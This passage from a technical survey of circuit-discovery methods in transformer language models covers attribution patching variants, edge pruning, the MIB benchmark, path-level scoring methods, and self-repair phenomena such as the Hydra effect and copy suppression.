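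After scoring the edges, Syed and colleagues kept those with the largest absolute scores. On three tasks with known sub-circuits, this gave a larger area under the curve than ACDC overall, although ACDC with KL divergence did better on one of them.

EAP's success is odd because it only approximates what ACDC measures. Syed and colleagues compared its estimates with true patching effects on the docstring task and found a weak relationship ($R^2 = 0.27$). The estimates also tended to be about twice as large as the real effects. So EAP's success can't come from estimating patching accurately. They suggest using EAP to discard most edges and then running ACDC on the rest, which worked better than EAP alone.

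### Averaging the slope along the way

The formula fails wherever the slope at the clean input is zero. When both inputs to the OR gate are 1, the output is flat around that point, so attribution patching gives both edges a score of zero and misses the gate. Using KL divergence from the clean run as the metric causes the same failure for every edge, because the divergence is at its minimum at the clean input.

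Hanna and colleagues fix this with integrated gradients, a technique from earlier work on which input words matter to a prediction. They blend the token embeddings of the two prompts in $m$ steps, measure the slope at each step, and average:

$$(z'_u - z_u)^{\top}\; \frac{1}{m} \sum_{k=1}^{m} \frac{\partial M\big(x' + \tfrac{k}{m}(x - x')\big)}{\partial\, \mathrm{in}_v}$$

In this formula, $x$ and $x'$ are the embeddings of the clean and counterfactual prompts. Suppose both inputs of the OR gate rise together from 0 to 1, and take $m = 5$. The slope is 1 at 0.2 and 0.4, and 0 at 0.6, 0.8 and 1, so the average is 0.4. Each edge then scores −0.4, and the method keeps both.

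Five steps were enough in practice, so the method takes about five times as long as plain EAP. A variant blends each layer's activations instead of the embeddings, and its running time also grows with the number of layers.

Hanna and colleagues compared the two methods on six tasks in GPT-2 small, looking for sub-circuits with 1–2% of the edges and at least 85% of the model's performance. They picked edges with a greedy search, then deleted nodes with no remaining inputs or outputs. Plain EAP did worst on subject–verb agreement. The deletion step removed its sub-circuits of 100 and 200 edges entirely because they contained so many disconnected heads, and even its sub-circuits of nearly 1,000 edges reproduced none of the model's performance. One cause was a low score for the edge from the embedding to the first MLP block. Integrated gradients scored that edge highly and avoided the problem.

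On IOI, though, sub-circuits found with both methods levelled off at about 60% of the model's performance, while those found with true patching scores exceeded 80%. Integrated gradients did not consistently estimate individual patching effects more accurately than plain EAP, but they agreed better with true patching on roughly the top 50 edges, which matter most for a small sub-circuit.

### Saturated attention and cancelling effects

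Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, looked for important components that attribution patching misses. They worked with nodes at the level of heads or single neurons at each token position, in Pythia models of up to 12 billion parameters. Patching every such node exactly is impractical in large models. The 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla, for example, has 2.7 billion neuron nodes on a prompt of 1,024 tokens. They therefore used attribution patching to rank the nodes, then patched the top ones exactly. This exposes components that scored too high, but one that scored far too low may never be tested.

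The linear estimate can miss an edge when attention is already close to its limit. When only one key changes, the attention weight on it is an S-shaped function of the dot product between query and key. If the dot product exceeds the combined score of the other keys by 8, the weight is 0.9997. If patching the key removes this advantage, the weight falls to 0.5. But the curve is nearly flat at 8, so the linear estimate predicts a fall of only 0.003, which is nearly 200 times too small.

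Their remedy is to compute the softmax exactly and use the linear approximation only from that point on. For a query, the estimate becomes

$$(A_{\text{patched}} - A_{\text{clean}})^{\top}\, \frac{\partial M}{\partial A}$$

where $A$ is the head's row of attention weights. The same idea works for keys, and correcting all queries and keys costs less than two extra forward passes.

The other kind of miss occurs when direct and indirect effects nearly cancel. Suppose a component has a direct effect of −1 and an indirect effect of +0.9, for a total of −0.1. If the linear approximation overstates the indirect effect by 10%, giving +0.99, the estimated total is −0.01, a tenth of its true size.

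To break up such cancellations, Kramár and colleagues use a procedure called GradDrop. It repeats the backward pass once for each of the model's $L$ layers, each time setting the gradient through one layer's contribution to the residual stream to zero. This is the same as holding that layer at its clean output, so routes through it no longer count. Write $\hat{I}_\ell(n)$ for the resulting estimate for node $n$ when layer $\ell$ is blocked. The score is

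$$\hat{c}(n) = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{L-1} \sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \big|\hat{I}_\ell(n)\big|\right]$$

averaged over pairs of prompts. Taking absolute values before adding stops the estimates from cancelling again. The divisor is $L - 1$ because blocking the node's own layer removes its direct effect, which therefore survives in only $L - 1$ of the estimates.

In the example above, let the model have 12 layers and let the whole indirect effect run through one of them. Blocking that layer gives an estimate of −1, blocking the component's own layer gives 0, and blocking any of the other ten gives −0.01. The score is $(1 + 0 + 10 \times 0.01)/11 = 0.1$, ten times the plain estimate. (It matches the true size only by luck.)

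GradDrop adds $L$ backward passes to attribution patching, or about half that if one reuses intermediate results. Kramár and colleagues call attribution patching with both corrections AtP\*.

They tested the cancellation explanation on Pythia-12B, using a prompt that asks for Barcelona's country and a counterfactual about Beijing. For each neuron, they divided the size of its direct effect by the size of its total effect. The three most important neurons that GradDrop recovered had ratios of 5.35, 12.2 and 0, while the median was 0.77 among nodes with any direct effect. The first two fit the explanation well, because indirect effects must cancel most of a direct effect that is 5 or 12 times the total. The third has no direct effect, so it must have been missed for another reason, perhaps because its indirect effects cancel each other.

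GradDrop helps less when one averages over many prompts, because cancellations tend to differ from prompt to prompt. No correction guarantees finding every important node, so Kramár and colleagues also patch random groups of the low-ranked nodes to put a statistical upper limit on the largest effect they could have overlooked.

### Learning a mask over all edges

ACDC tests each edge in the context of earlier removals, and attribution patching scores each edge as if all the others stayed in place. Edge pruning instead adjusts all the edges together. In the formula for running a sub-circuit, an indicator of 1 or 0 marked each edge as kept or ablated. *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning* lets this indicator take any value in between:

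$$\mathrm{in}_v = \sum_{u \to v} \big( m_{uv}\, z_u + (1 - m_{uv})\, z'_u \big), \qquad 0 \le m_{uv} \le 1$$

Gradient descent trains only the mask values $m_{uv}$, not the model's weights. The training loss is the KL divergence from the full model plus a penalty that pushes the share of removed edges towards a target. Random noise during training and a stretched scale make the masks more likely to settle at exactly 0 or 1, and a final cut-off rounds the rest. The researchers at first had trouble removing enough edges, so they added a second mask for each node, which lets training switch off all of the node's outgoing edges together.

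They compared the three methods on IOI prompts from 30 templates, with about 96.6% of edges removed:

| Method | KL divergence, 200 prompts | Time | KL divergence, 100,000 prompts | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACDC | 0.92 | 5.2 hours | Too slow to run | – |
| EAP | 3.47 | 21 seconds | 3.78 | 3.4 hours |
| Edge pruning | 0.25 | 46 minutes | 0.20 | 51 minutes |

For comparison, choosing at random between the two names would give 0.69. Edge pruning also recovered the exact sub-circuits of two small compiled transformers. The method's advantage was small on the simplest tasks, which used a single template or had only "he" and "she" as answers.

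It could also handle CodeLlama-13B, which has 3.88 million edges, on the task of evaluating expressions such as "(not False) and False". When the prompt contained instructions, a sub-circuit of 1,041 edges got 79.25% right, while the full model got 82%. When the prompt contained worked examples instead, a sub-circuit of 1,464 edges got 87.25% right, while the full model got 89.25%. The two sub-circuits shared 653 edges, which on their own got 72.5% right with instructions and 68.25% with examples.

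This took 32 high-end graphics processors. Edges that lead into different nodes can carry different mixtures of clean and counterfactual values, so the software has to store every component's output separately instead of keeping one running total for the residual stream. This uses much more memory. A thousand edges is still too many for a person to interpret easily. Training all the masks together also doesn't solve the OR-gate problem, because the penalty on size is lower when the circuit keeps one sufficient input instead of both. Conmy and colleagues saw this with the older component-mask method, which found only one of the gate's inputs.

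### Token positions and smaller search spaces

Most of these searches treat an attention head as one node across all token positions, which can hide differences in what it does at each position. In the docstring task, one head has separate functions at two positions, and ACDC could not separate them. An edge that helps at one position and hurts at another can also get a score near zero when the method adds its effects across positions.

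When prompts all have the same structure, each position can have its own nodes. Conmy and colleagues describe a search on sentences like "So Sarah is a really nice person, isn't", which separated five positions and grouped the others. An MLP block in the middle of the model mattered at the word "is", apparently because information about the name collects there. *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* extends EAP to prompts of different lengths. It divides each prompt into spans by role, such as the subject or the second name, and scores edges between spans. A language model can propose the spans. The resulting sub-circuits were smaller for the same faithfulness, but the search now depends on a person or model dividing the prompts sensibly.

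Accelerated path patching shrinks the search in a different way, by discarding heads before any path patching begins. The shortcut by Andersen and colleagues gives each weight a score

$$|W_{ij}| \cdot \lVert X_{\text{clean}} - X_{\text{counterfactual}} \rVert_2$$

where $W$ is a weight matrix and $X$ holds the activations that enter it. A head that behaves the same on both prompts gets a score near zero. The ordinary pruning score also combines weights with activations, but it doesn't compare the two prompts, so it often discards heads that matter only for the task. On a pronoun task in GPT-2 small, ordinary pruning needed 87 heads to match the performance of path patching, and the contrastive score needed 38. Neither method alone gave sub-circuits as small as those from path patching. Andersen and colleagues therefore keep every head that either method selects and run path patching on those,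 with the savings and missed heads described earlier.

### How the MIB benchmark scores a search

Comparing these methods is hard when each paper uses its own tasks and cut-offs. Mueller and colleagues built the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB) to fix both. It has four tasks (IOI, arithmetic, simple multiple-choice questions about colours, and school science questions) and four models. For a sub-circuit $C$ in a network $N$, it defines faithfulness as

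$$f(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(N) - m(\varnothing)}$$

where $m$ is the logit difference and $\varnothing$ is the network with every edge ablated. A value of 0 means that the sub-circuit recovers nothing, and 1 means that it matches the full network. It can exceed 1 if the sub-circuit leaves out components that oppose the right answer.

A method must supply sub-circuits of nine sizes, from 0.1% to 50% of the edges. With $C_k$ as the sub-circuit containing a share $k$ of the edges, the benchmark then computes two areas:

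$$\mathrm{CPR} = \int_0^1 f(C_k)\, dk, \qquad \mathrm{CMD} = \int_0^1 \big|1 - f(C_k)\big|\, dk$$

The circuit performance ratio (CPR) is higher for sub-circuits that do the task more strongly, even if they surpass the full network. The circuit–model distance (CMD) measures how far sub-circuits are from matching the full network, so 0 is perfect. A method whose sub-circuits recover nothing at any of the nine sizes would have a CMD of 0.75, about the same as scoring edges at random.

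Since both integrals weight all shares of edges equally, the small sub-circuits that researchers most want hardly affect the result. A method that recovered nothing with 1% of the edges and everything from 2% onwards would have a CMD of about 0.015, close to the best scores on IOI. The measure also depends only on the two answer tokens, which is one reason EAP can do well here and badly in the KL comparison above.

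*Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) objects to CMD for a different reason. A method that correctly finds strong negative components will include them early, which lowers $f$ and worsens its CMD score. Mueller and colleagues defend CMD as the better measure when the aim is to explain everything the model does, including what works against the right answer.

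### Standings by model and task

Mueller and colleagues found that EAP with integrated gradients on the inputs did best on average in their tests. Exact patching of every edge got a CMD of 0.02 on IOI in GPT-2 small but 0.49 in Qwen-2.5, where the integrated-gradient methods got 0.01 to 0.02. Exact patching was so slow that they had to run it on fewer prompts, which may explain part of the gap. It also measures one edge at a time, which may not predict the effect of changing thousands of edges together.

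*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports the results of an open competition on the benchmark. *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task* describes one team's method, which averaged the scores of three versions of EAP. The team's hybrid ensemble also included edge pruning, with the masks starting from EAP scores. Another team, Nikankin and colleagues, changed how edges are selected after scoring. They dropped edges whose scores changed sign between samples of prompts, reserved a share of the circuit for edges with positive scores, and chose the final set by integer programming. A third team scored whole paths.

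The table shows the best result for each model-task pair as of November 2025, on test prompts hidden from the teams. "IG" stands for integrated gradients.

| Task | Model | Lowest CMD | Method | Highest CPR | Method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | GPT-2 small | 0.02 | EAP ensemble, edge selection and path scoring (tied) | 2.43 | Hybrid ensemble |
| IOI | Qwen-2.5 0.5B | 0.01 | IG on activations and edge selection (tied) | 1.88 | Both ensembles (tied) |
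| IOI | Gemma-2 2B | 0.03 | IG on activations | 3.20 | IG on inputs |
| IOI | Llama-3.1 8B | 0.01 | Four methods tied | 2.39 | Edge selection |
| Arithmetic | Llama-3.1 8B | 0.00 | Both IG methods (tied) | 1.04 | Edge selection |
| Multiple choice | Qwen-2.5 0.5B | 0.04 | Hybrid ensemble | 1.19 | Hybrid ensemble |
| Multiple choice | Gemma-2 2B | 0.06 | IG on inputs | 1.71 | IG on nodes |
| Multiple choice | Llama-3.1 8B | 0.09 | Plain EAP | 1.87 | IG on nodes |
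| Science, easy | Gemma-2 2B | 0.03 | Edge selection | 1.70 | IG on activations |
| Science, easy | Llama-3.1 8B | 0.11 | Plain EAP and IG on inputs (tied) | 1.04 | IG on inputs |
| Science, hard | Llama-3.1 8B | 0.18 | Plain EAP | 0.98 | IG on inputs |

No method is best in every case, and the ensembles were tested only on GPT-2 small and Qwen. IOI is close to solved by this measure, while the science questions leave more room for improvement. The two scores can also rank the same method very differently. On multiple-choice questions in Llama, scoring nodes with integrated gradients gave the highest CPR but a CMD of 0.33, much worse than the best methods. Its sub-circuits gave much more confident answers than the model they were supposed to explain.

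Work in 2026 has mostly tried to improve the gradient. Relevance patching, which Li and Subramani used alongside integrated gradients, replaces the gradient with a signal that conserves total attribution from layer to layer, and needs only one backward pass. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) tests relevance patching on MIB with Llama 3.1, as a direct substitute for integrated gradients. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) adds a second-order correction to the linear formula. *Beyond Patching* uses a spectral analysis of gradients, and argues for methods that need no counterfactual prompt, because matched pairs are hard to write for natural text or for behaviour that takes several steps. One toolkit, *CircuitKIT* (2026), now lists 13 discovery algorithms.

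### Every edge score mixes many paths

All of these methods score or select edges, and each edge in a residual network belongs to a very large number of paths. In the attribution formula, the difference $z'_u - z_u$ combines what reaches $u$ by every route from the input, and the slope at $v$ combines every route from $v$ to the logits. Arad and colleagues note that exact patching also ablates all the paths that share the edge.

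In GPT-2 small, the edge from induction head 5.5 to S-inhibition head 8.6 lies on about 418 billion paths, because there are $26^5$, or about 11.9 million, paths from the embedding to head 5.5 and 35,152 from head 8.6 to the logits. The edge gets a single score for all of these paths.

Selecting edges doesn't always isolate the paths that matter. Suppose nodes $a$ and $c$ both feed $b$, which feeds $d$ and $e$, and the behaviour depends only on the paths $a \to b \to d$ and $c \to b \to e$. A sub-circuit containing both paths must include all four edges, which also form the paths $a \to b \to e$ and $c \to b \to d$.

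## Scoring whole paths from input to output

Because a set of edges can't always isolate the paths that matter, some researchers score complete paths from the embedding to the logits. Their scores measure different things, and only some are causal.

### Passing on only the change

*IPE* (Brunello, Cerutti and colleagues, 2025) introduced Isolating Path Effects, a method that measures the effect of changing the signal on one path only. The tree form of path patching measures the same quantity, but Isolating Path Effects does so without a tree.

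Take a path from the embedding $a$ through components $b$ and $c$ to the logits. An ordinary run on the clean prompt supplies the inputs $x_b$ and $x_c$. Let $m_a$ be the embedding's clean output and $m'_a$ its counterfactual output. The input to $b$ is a sum in which $m_a$ is one term, so replacing that term shifts the input by exactly $m'_a - m_a$. The resulting change in $b$'s output is then the only thing that changes in $c$'s input:

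$$\begin{aligned}
\Delta_a &= m'_a - m_a \\
\Delta_b &= f_b(x_b + \Delta_a) - f_b(x_b) \\
\Delta_c &= f_c(x_c + \Delta_b) - f_c(x_c)
\end{aligned}$$

The last step adds $\Delta_c$ to the clean final residual stream and computes the logits. Starting with $\Delta_a = -m_a$ removes the path instead of giving it a counterfactual signal.

The two-block network used earlier to illustrate the tree has $f_0(x) = 2x$ and $f_1(z) = \max(0, z - 2)$, and $x$ falls from 1 to 0. Along the path through both blocks, the input changes by −1, the output of $f_0$ by −2, and the output of $f_1$ by $f_1(1) - f_1(3) = -1$, which matches the result from the tree.

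Patching the edge from $b$ to $c$ would instead send $c$ the change in $b$'s whole output, and every later component would respond to the change in $c$. Isolating a single path also takes little compute, because the calculation runs only the components on that path.

### Searching backwards from the logits

GPT-2 small has about $10^{17}$ paths, so Brunello and colleagues build them backwards from the logits. To score a partial path that starts at some component $u$, they send the change in $u$'s whole output along the rest of the path. If the score reaches a threshold, they extend the path back one step to each component that feeds $u$. Otherwise they discard the partial path and every longer path that ends with it.

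They also considered searching forwards from the embedding. But scoring an incomplete path exactly would then require running the rest of the model, and a gradient estimate did badly in the early layers, where wrong decisions do the most harm.

The backward search assumes that extending a path can't increase its effect. Brunello and colleagues justify this by observing that longer paths tend to matter less, but cancellation can make the assumption false. Suppose $u = p + q$, where $p$ is 1 and $q$ is −1 on the clean prompt, and both are 0 on the counterfactual one. Then $u$ is 0 on both prompts, so the partial path from $u$ scores zero and the search drops it. But the path through $p$ has an effect of −1 and the path through $q$ has an effect of +1. Components that erase what earlier ones wrote, like those in GELU-4L, could produce this pattern.

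Redundancy causes a different failure. If $u$ is an OR gate whose inputs are both 1, the partial path from $u$ passes the threshold, but changing either input alone leaves $u$'s output at 1. The search then drops both extensions and may never complete a path through $u$.

### Results on IOI and a larger model

With a threshold of $10^{-4}$, the search recovered 97.5% of the nodes and 47.6% of the edges in the IOI sub-circuit of Wang and colleagues. These figures measure only how much of that sub-circuit the search found, so they wouldn't fall if it also included many wrong components. Combining the results of removing paths with those of replacing their signals recovered every node.

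On the MIB benchmark, the method did very well on GPT-2 small and badly on Qwen-2.5. Each cell gives the circuit performance ratio (higher is better), then the circuit–model distance (0 is best).

| Method | IOI, GPT-2 small | IOI, Qwen-2.5 | Multiple choice, Qwen-2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paths, counterfactual signal | 2.24 / 0.02 | 0.35 / 0.57 | 0.45 / 0.54 |
| Paths, signal removed | 0.72 / 0.28 | 0.42 / 0.58 | 0.47 / 0.53 |
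| Exact patching of single edges | 2.30 / 0.02 | 1.21 / 0.49 | 0.85 / 0.36 |
| Random | 0.25 / 0.75 | 0.28 / 0.72 | 0.27 / 0.73 |

Brunello and colleagues suspect that the search found too few edges in Qwen, which has many more layers. The search keeps scoring new paths that reuse the same edges. A lower threshold should help, but the number of paths to examine grows exponentially as the threshold falls. They consider the current version unsuitable for much larger models. Arad and colleagues did not compare the running times of the competing methods.

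Even on GPT-2 small, the path method did no better than exact edge patching. The benchmark is unlikely to show an advantage for scoring paths, because it accepts only scores for nodes or edges. Brunello and colleagues therefore had to give each edge the sum of the scores of all the paths that use it. Summing loses the information about which edges belong together, which was the reason for scoring paths.

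### Skill paths and compensation terms

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Skill Path*, give a separate term to the part of an MLP block's output that doesn't belong to any single path. With $X$ for the stream entering a layer and $A$ for the attention output, they write

$$\mathrm{MLP}(X + A) = \mathrm{MLP}(X) + \mathrm{MLP}(A) + \mathrm{Cps}(X)$$

where $\mathrm{Cps}$ is the compensation term. In the earlier example of a block that outputs the amount by which its input exceeds 1.5, with two incoming signals of 1, the first two terms are zero and the compensation term is 0.5.

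In GPT-2 small, this turns each layer into a sum of 29 terms. They are the skip connection, the 12 attention heads, the MLP block applied to the layer's input, the MLP block applied to each head's output (12 terms), two compensation terms, and a bias term. The sum is exact because the compensation terms are defined as the remainder.

However, an effect that needs two signals to arrive together goes into a compensation term. The paths run only through the other terms, so such an effect belongs to no path. The decomposition also doesn't make a layer linear in the layers before it, because $X$ is the sum of the outputs of earlier components and $\mathrm{MLP}(X)$ is still a nonlinear function of that sum.

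ACDC then prunes this graph separately for each group of ten prompts. Chen, Yang and colleagues expect the pruned graphs to contain paths unrelated to the skill under study, because predicting ordinary text uses many skills at once. In one of their examples, GPT-2 small continues "Generate a question with a" with "question". The model might be repeating the earlier "a question", or using the other words to predict the answer. Sometimes the last token alone is enough to predict the next one, as when "Bacon" follows "Francis".

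To separate these causes, they make two altered versions of each text, one that keeps the background influence of the other words but not the skill, and one that keeps only what the last token predicts. They prune the graph for each version too. A path $P$ counts towards the skill only if it survives for the original text and for neither altered version:

$$\mathrm{Eff}_{\text{skill}}(P) = \frac{\#\{\text{samples with } P \in G_{\text{original}},\; P \notin G_{\text{background}},\; P \notin G_{\text{self}}\}}{\#\{\text{all samples}\}}$$

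The final set contains the paths whose score exceeds a threshold. Thresholds between 0.6 and 0.7 worked best. Because the score is a frequency, a path with a tiny effect on every prompt can outscore one with a large effect on half of them.

Chen, Yang and colleagues studied three skills: using the previous token, induction, and in-context learning (answering by analogy with examples in the prompt). When they removed each skill's paths (between 325 and 622), the model still gave its original answer at most 8% of the time, compared with 18% to 30% after they removed 500 random paths. But removing any one skill's paths also destroyed performance on all the other skills. The experiment therefore shows that these paths are important to the model's performance, but gives little evidence that each set is specific to its own skill.

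Paths for the previous-token skill lay mostly in layers 0 to 2, and paths for induction mostly in layers 0 to 6. Both sets also had heavily used components in the last layer. In-context learning used nearly all layers. Chen, Yang and colleagues take this as evidence that complex skills build on simpler ones. They also report that 74% of the edges in the induction paths appear in the previous-token paths, compared with 19% for the sub-circuits from ACDC alone. However, testing whether induction contains the simpler skill requires the reverse measure, the share of previous-token edges that appear in the induction paths.

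### Tracing credit from a single run

Chen, Plaat and van Stein (2026), in *Every Component Is a Lookup*, trace paths without changing anything in the model. Their method, UNPACK, uses the fact that heads and MLP blocks both compute a weighted sum of values, $\sum_i \phi(S)_i U_i$. In a head, $i$ runs over earlier positions and the weights $\phi(S)_i$ are the attention weights. In an MLP block, $i$ runs over neurons, the weights are their activations and the values are rows of the second weight matrix. The method runs the model once, holds all these weights fixed and passes credit for the answer backwards:

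1. Give each component credit equal to its direct contribution to the logit difference.
2. Split a component's credit $I$ among its positions or neurons, in proportion to how much each contributed along the direction $d$:

$$I_i = I \cdot \frac{\phi(S)_i \langle U_i, d \rangle}{\sum_k \phi(S)_k \langle U_k, d \rangle}$$

3. Divide each share among the earlier components that produced it. A neuron's share goes to the components that contributed to its input. A head's share splits into three equal parts, for the query, key and value, and each part goes to the components behind that input.
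4. Repeat until all the credit reaches the embeddings.

In step 2, $d$ is at first the direction that raises the logit difference, and afterwards the direction of the attention heads' or MLP block's actual output.

Recording each step shows which components a path passes through. The strongest path into the value of S-inhibition head 8.6 runs from the embedding of the second "John" through the first MLP block. The next two strongest pass through induction heads 5.5 and 6.9. The three-way split in step 3 is fixed in advance, so the method can rank the heads that feed a query but can't determine whether the query matters more than the value.

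Chen, Plaat and van Stein checked the paths against the IOI sub-circuit by starting the trace at known heads on 100 prompts. They ranked the earlier heads by the credit that reached them through a given input.

| Traced from | Through | Expected heads | Median rank | Found in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name movers | Query | S-inhibition | 1 | 100% |
| Name movers | Key | S-inhibition | 10 | 48% |
| S-inhibition heads | Value | Duplicate token | 1 | 95% |
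| S-inhibition heads | Value | Induction | 2 | 96% |
| Induction heads | Key | Previous token | 3 | 98% |

The method thus finds the S-inhibition heads where path patching did, in the name movers' queries. However, the rankings leave out layer 0, which contains two of the three duplicate token heads, so head 3.0 was the only duplicate token head used to test that connection. Including layer 0 made some of the ranks worse, because components there score highly on any prompt.

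Chen, Plaat and van Stein compared IOI prompts with matched prompts in which no name repeats. In layers 2 to 6, heads from the known connections appeared in the traces 30 to 70 percentage points less often without the repetition. The strongest other components dropped by at most 19 points at any layer, and those in layer 0 hardly changed. The researchers conclude that layer 0 acts like a constant bias. They needed a counterfactual prompt to show this, which removes part of the method's main advantage.

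### Do the scores add up?

The effects from Isolating Path Effects don't generally add up to the total effect. In the two-block example, they added up to −5, while the total effect was −4. Skill Path's frequencies don't measure effects, so adding them is meaningless.

UNPACK's credit would add up if step 2 used the formula exactly as written. But when positive and negative contributions nearly cancel, the denominator approaches zero and the shares become very large. Contributions of 5 and −4 would turn one unit of credit into 5 and −4 units. The researchers therefore set a floor for the denominator at 80% of the sum of absolute values, which is 7.2 here. The shares become 0.69 and −0.56, so only 0.14 of the original unit moves on. The floor loses some credit, but without it the method's ranking of input tokens was no better than chance on 15 test prompts.

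Exact sums are possible if we replace every later block by its linear approximation around the clean run. With $A$ and $M$ for the linearised attention and MLP of one layer, *How Do Deep Networks Encode and Selectively Use Information?* expands a small change $v$ as

$$(I + M)(I + A)\,v = v + Av + Mv + MAv$$

This splits the change exactly among the four routes through the layer, but it describes only small changes, and swapping one name for another may be too large a change.

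| Method | What the score measures | Causal? | Do path scores add up? | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isolating Path Effects | Effect of changing one path | Yes, for that change | Not in general | Number of paths grows exponentially as the threshold falls |
| Skill Path | How often a path survives pruning | Indirectly, through the pruning | No | A full edge search for three versions of each text |
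| UNPACK | Share of credit for the answer | No | Only without the floor | One model run, then listing the paths |

Skill Path requires the most computation. Its graph has $66 \times 26^2 = 44{,}616$ edges in GPT-2 small, the only model on which Chen, Yang and colleagues tested it. UNPACK requires much less computation, but listing its paths still requires dropping those with little credit, and deep models may have many such paths that matter together.

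Adding up scores over all paths can also favour whatever has the most paths. In a decoder-only transformer, early tokens have more paths to the final position than late ones. *RIFT* (2026) finds that this distorts scores that combine all the paths, and instead scores each token by its single best path.

Path scores are most practical once an edge or node search has narrowed the graph. In the IOI sub-circuit, the chain from previous token heads through induction heads and S-inhibition heads to the three main name movers contains at most $2 \times 4 \times 4 \times 3 = 96$ paths, if we count only heads and one connection between each pair. All 96 are easy to test, but heads in the same group do similar work, so changing one path at a time may have little effect even when the whole chain is essential. We would also have to change paths in groups, which the tree form of path patching allows.

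## Components that compensate for one another

In the IOI task, three main name mover heads copy "Mary" to the output. When Wang and colleagues ablated all three at once, the logit difference fell by only 5%. They repeated path patching to the logits with these heads still ablated and found that other heads now had direct effects. They called the eight with the largest effects backup name movers.

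On ordinary prompts, four of the backups already behave much like name movers. Two others attend equally to both names and copy both, one attends more to the first "John", and one seems to copy the subject of each clause. Wang and colleagues guessed that the backups result from dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training, so the model learns to work without them.

### The Hydra effect

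In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found similar compensation in a 7-billion-parameter, 32-layer version of Chinchilla. They used 1,209 prompts that call for a fact, such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of". For every attention layer and MLP block, they measured the direct and total effects on the logit of the model's top answer. They read the direct effect from the logits, holding the final normalisation fixed. For the total effect, they replaced the layer's output with its output on each of 15 other prompts and let everything after it respond.

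For most layers and prompts, the total effect of removing a layer was smaller than the direct effect. The researchers had expected it to be at least as large, because removing an important layer should also damage the layers that depend on it.

"The Hydra Effect: Emergent Self-repair in Language Model Computations" compares each later layer's direct effect before and after an attention layer is ablated. In one example, removing the attention in layer 18 made the attention in layer 20 raise the answer's logit by more than before, while the other attention layers hardly changed. The paper calls this the Hydra effect, after the monster that grew new heads. Many late MLP blocks lower the top answer's logit in the intact model, and they lowered it less once the attention layer promoting that answer was removed.

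McGrath and colleagues describe the two responses with a toy model, $y = x + f$, in which $x$ normally equals $u$:

$$f = -x \;\;\text{(erasure)}, \qquad f = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } x = u \\ u & \text{otherwise} \end{cases} \;\;\text{(self-repair)}$$

Setting $x$ to 0 leaves $y$ unchanged in both cases. Under erasure, $y$ was already 0 because $f$ cancelled $x$. Under self-repair, $y$ stays at $u$, as in the earlier backup example.

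In the real model, the compensation was partial, restoring about 70% of the lost logit in the middle layers. It was most predictable at layer 23, where the ablated layer's direct effect explained 92% of the variance in the compensation. After ablations in earlier layers, much of the compensation came from later attention layers. After ablations at layer 23, nearly all of it came from MLP blocks that reduced the logit less than they normally do.

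This Chinchilla model was trained without dropout, so dropout can't be necessary for self-repair. McGrath and colleagues conjecture that training may sometimes break components by accident, which would reward robustness as dropout does.

### Single heads on ordinary text

Removing a whole layer is a drastic change, and prompts about facts are a narrow sample. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, ablated one attention head at a time on ordinary text, replacing its output with its output on unrelated text. They defined

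$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{DE}$$

where $\Delta\text{logit}$ is the change in the logit of the correct next token and $\Delta\text{DE}$ is the change in the head's direct effect. If a head contributed 0.5 and ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is 0.3. For each head, they averaged over the 2% of tokens where its direct effect was largest. Many heads in the later layers of several models showed self-repair.

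Some of these heads were in the last layer of Pythia models, which run the heads and the MLP block of each layer side by side. No head or MLP block comes after them, so only the final normalisation could have compensated. With $S$ and $S'$ for its divisor before and after the ablation,

$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{DE}$$

The output of a head that promotes the right token tends to point in the same direction as the rest of the stream. Removing the head makes the stream smaller, so the normalization divisor shrinks and every remaining contribution grows. Suppose the correct token's logit is 15, the head contributes 0.5, and the ratio of the old divisor to the new one, $S/S'$, is 1.02. The logit changes by $0.30 - 0.51 = -0.21$, so the 2% change in scale offsets more than half of the loss.

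Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalisation compensates for around 30% of a head's direct effect on average. They treat the figure as rough because the per-token ratio took extreme values and they had to cap it between 0 and 100%.

Rushing and Nanda traced another part of self-repair to a few MLP neurons. The last MLP block in Llama-7B has 11,008 neurons. In over 40% of cases, the neuron that compensated most made up for at least 10% of a particular head's direct effect. Such neurons had often counteracted the head before the ablation and did so less afterward, which Rushing and Nanda call anti-erasure. The neurons involved differ from text to text. For one head in Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten strongest compensators on more than 16% of the tokens examined.

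Rushing and Nanda judged self-repair to be noisy and unlikely to have a single explanation. When the same head was ablated, later components could make up for almost none of the loss on one token and more than all of it on another, which improved the prediction. For some heads with large direct effects, there was no clear relation between the direct effect and the change in the logit. They also warned that ablation puts a model into states that perhaps no input would produce, and that some self-repair may be a side effect of this, as the part due to normalisation seems to be.

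One speculative explanation for why models might compensate is that the residual stream holds a provisional answer, and each layer may act to reduce its remaining error. Several heads could then be capable of the same job, and a later one would do it only if no earlier one had. In support of this, backup name movers sometimes copy names on ordinary text with nothing ablated. They also start copying names if they receive the stream that the name movers normally read. However, previous token heads and induction heads don't seem to have backups of this kind.

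### A head that suppresses predictions

Head 10.7, one of the negative name movers, has a general function that also produces self-repair. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023) studied it on ordinary text in *Copy Suppression*. In "All's fair in love and", earlier components predict "love" again because it has already appeared. Head 10.7 attends back to "love" and lowers its logit, which makes "war" more likely.

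To measure how much of the head's behaviour this explains, they removed everything else the head does. They let it read only from the 5% of earlier tokens that the model was predicting most strongly, and kept only the part of its output that lowers the logit of the token it reads. The restricted head reproduced 76.9% of the original head's direct effect on the model's predictions, measured by KL divergence.

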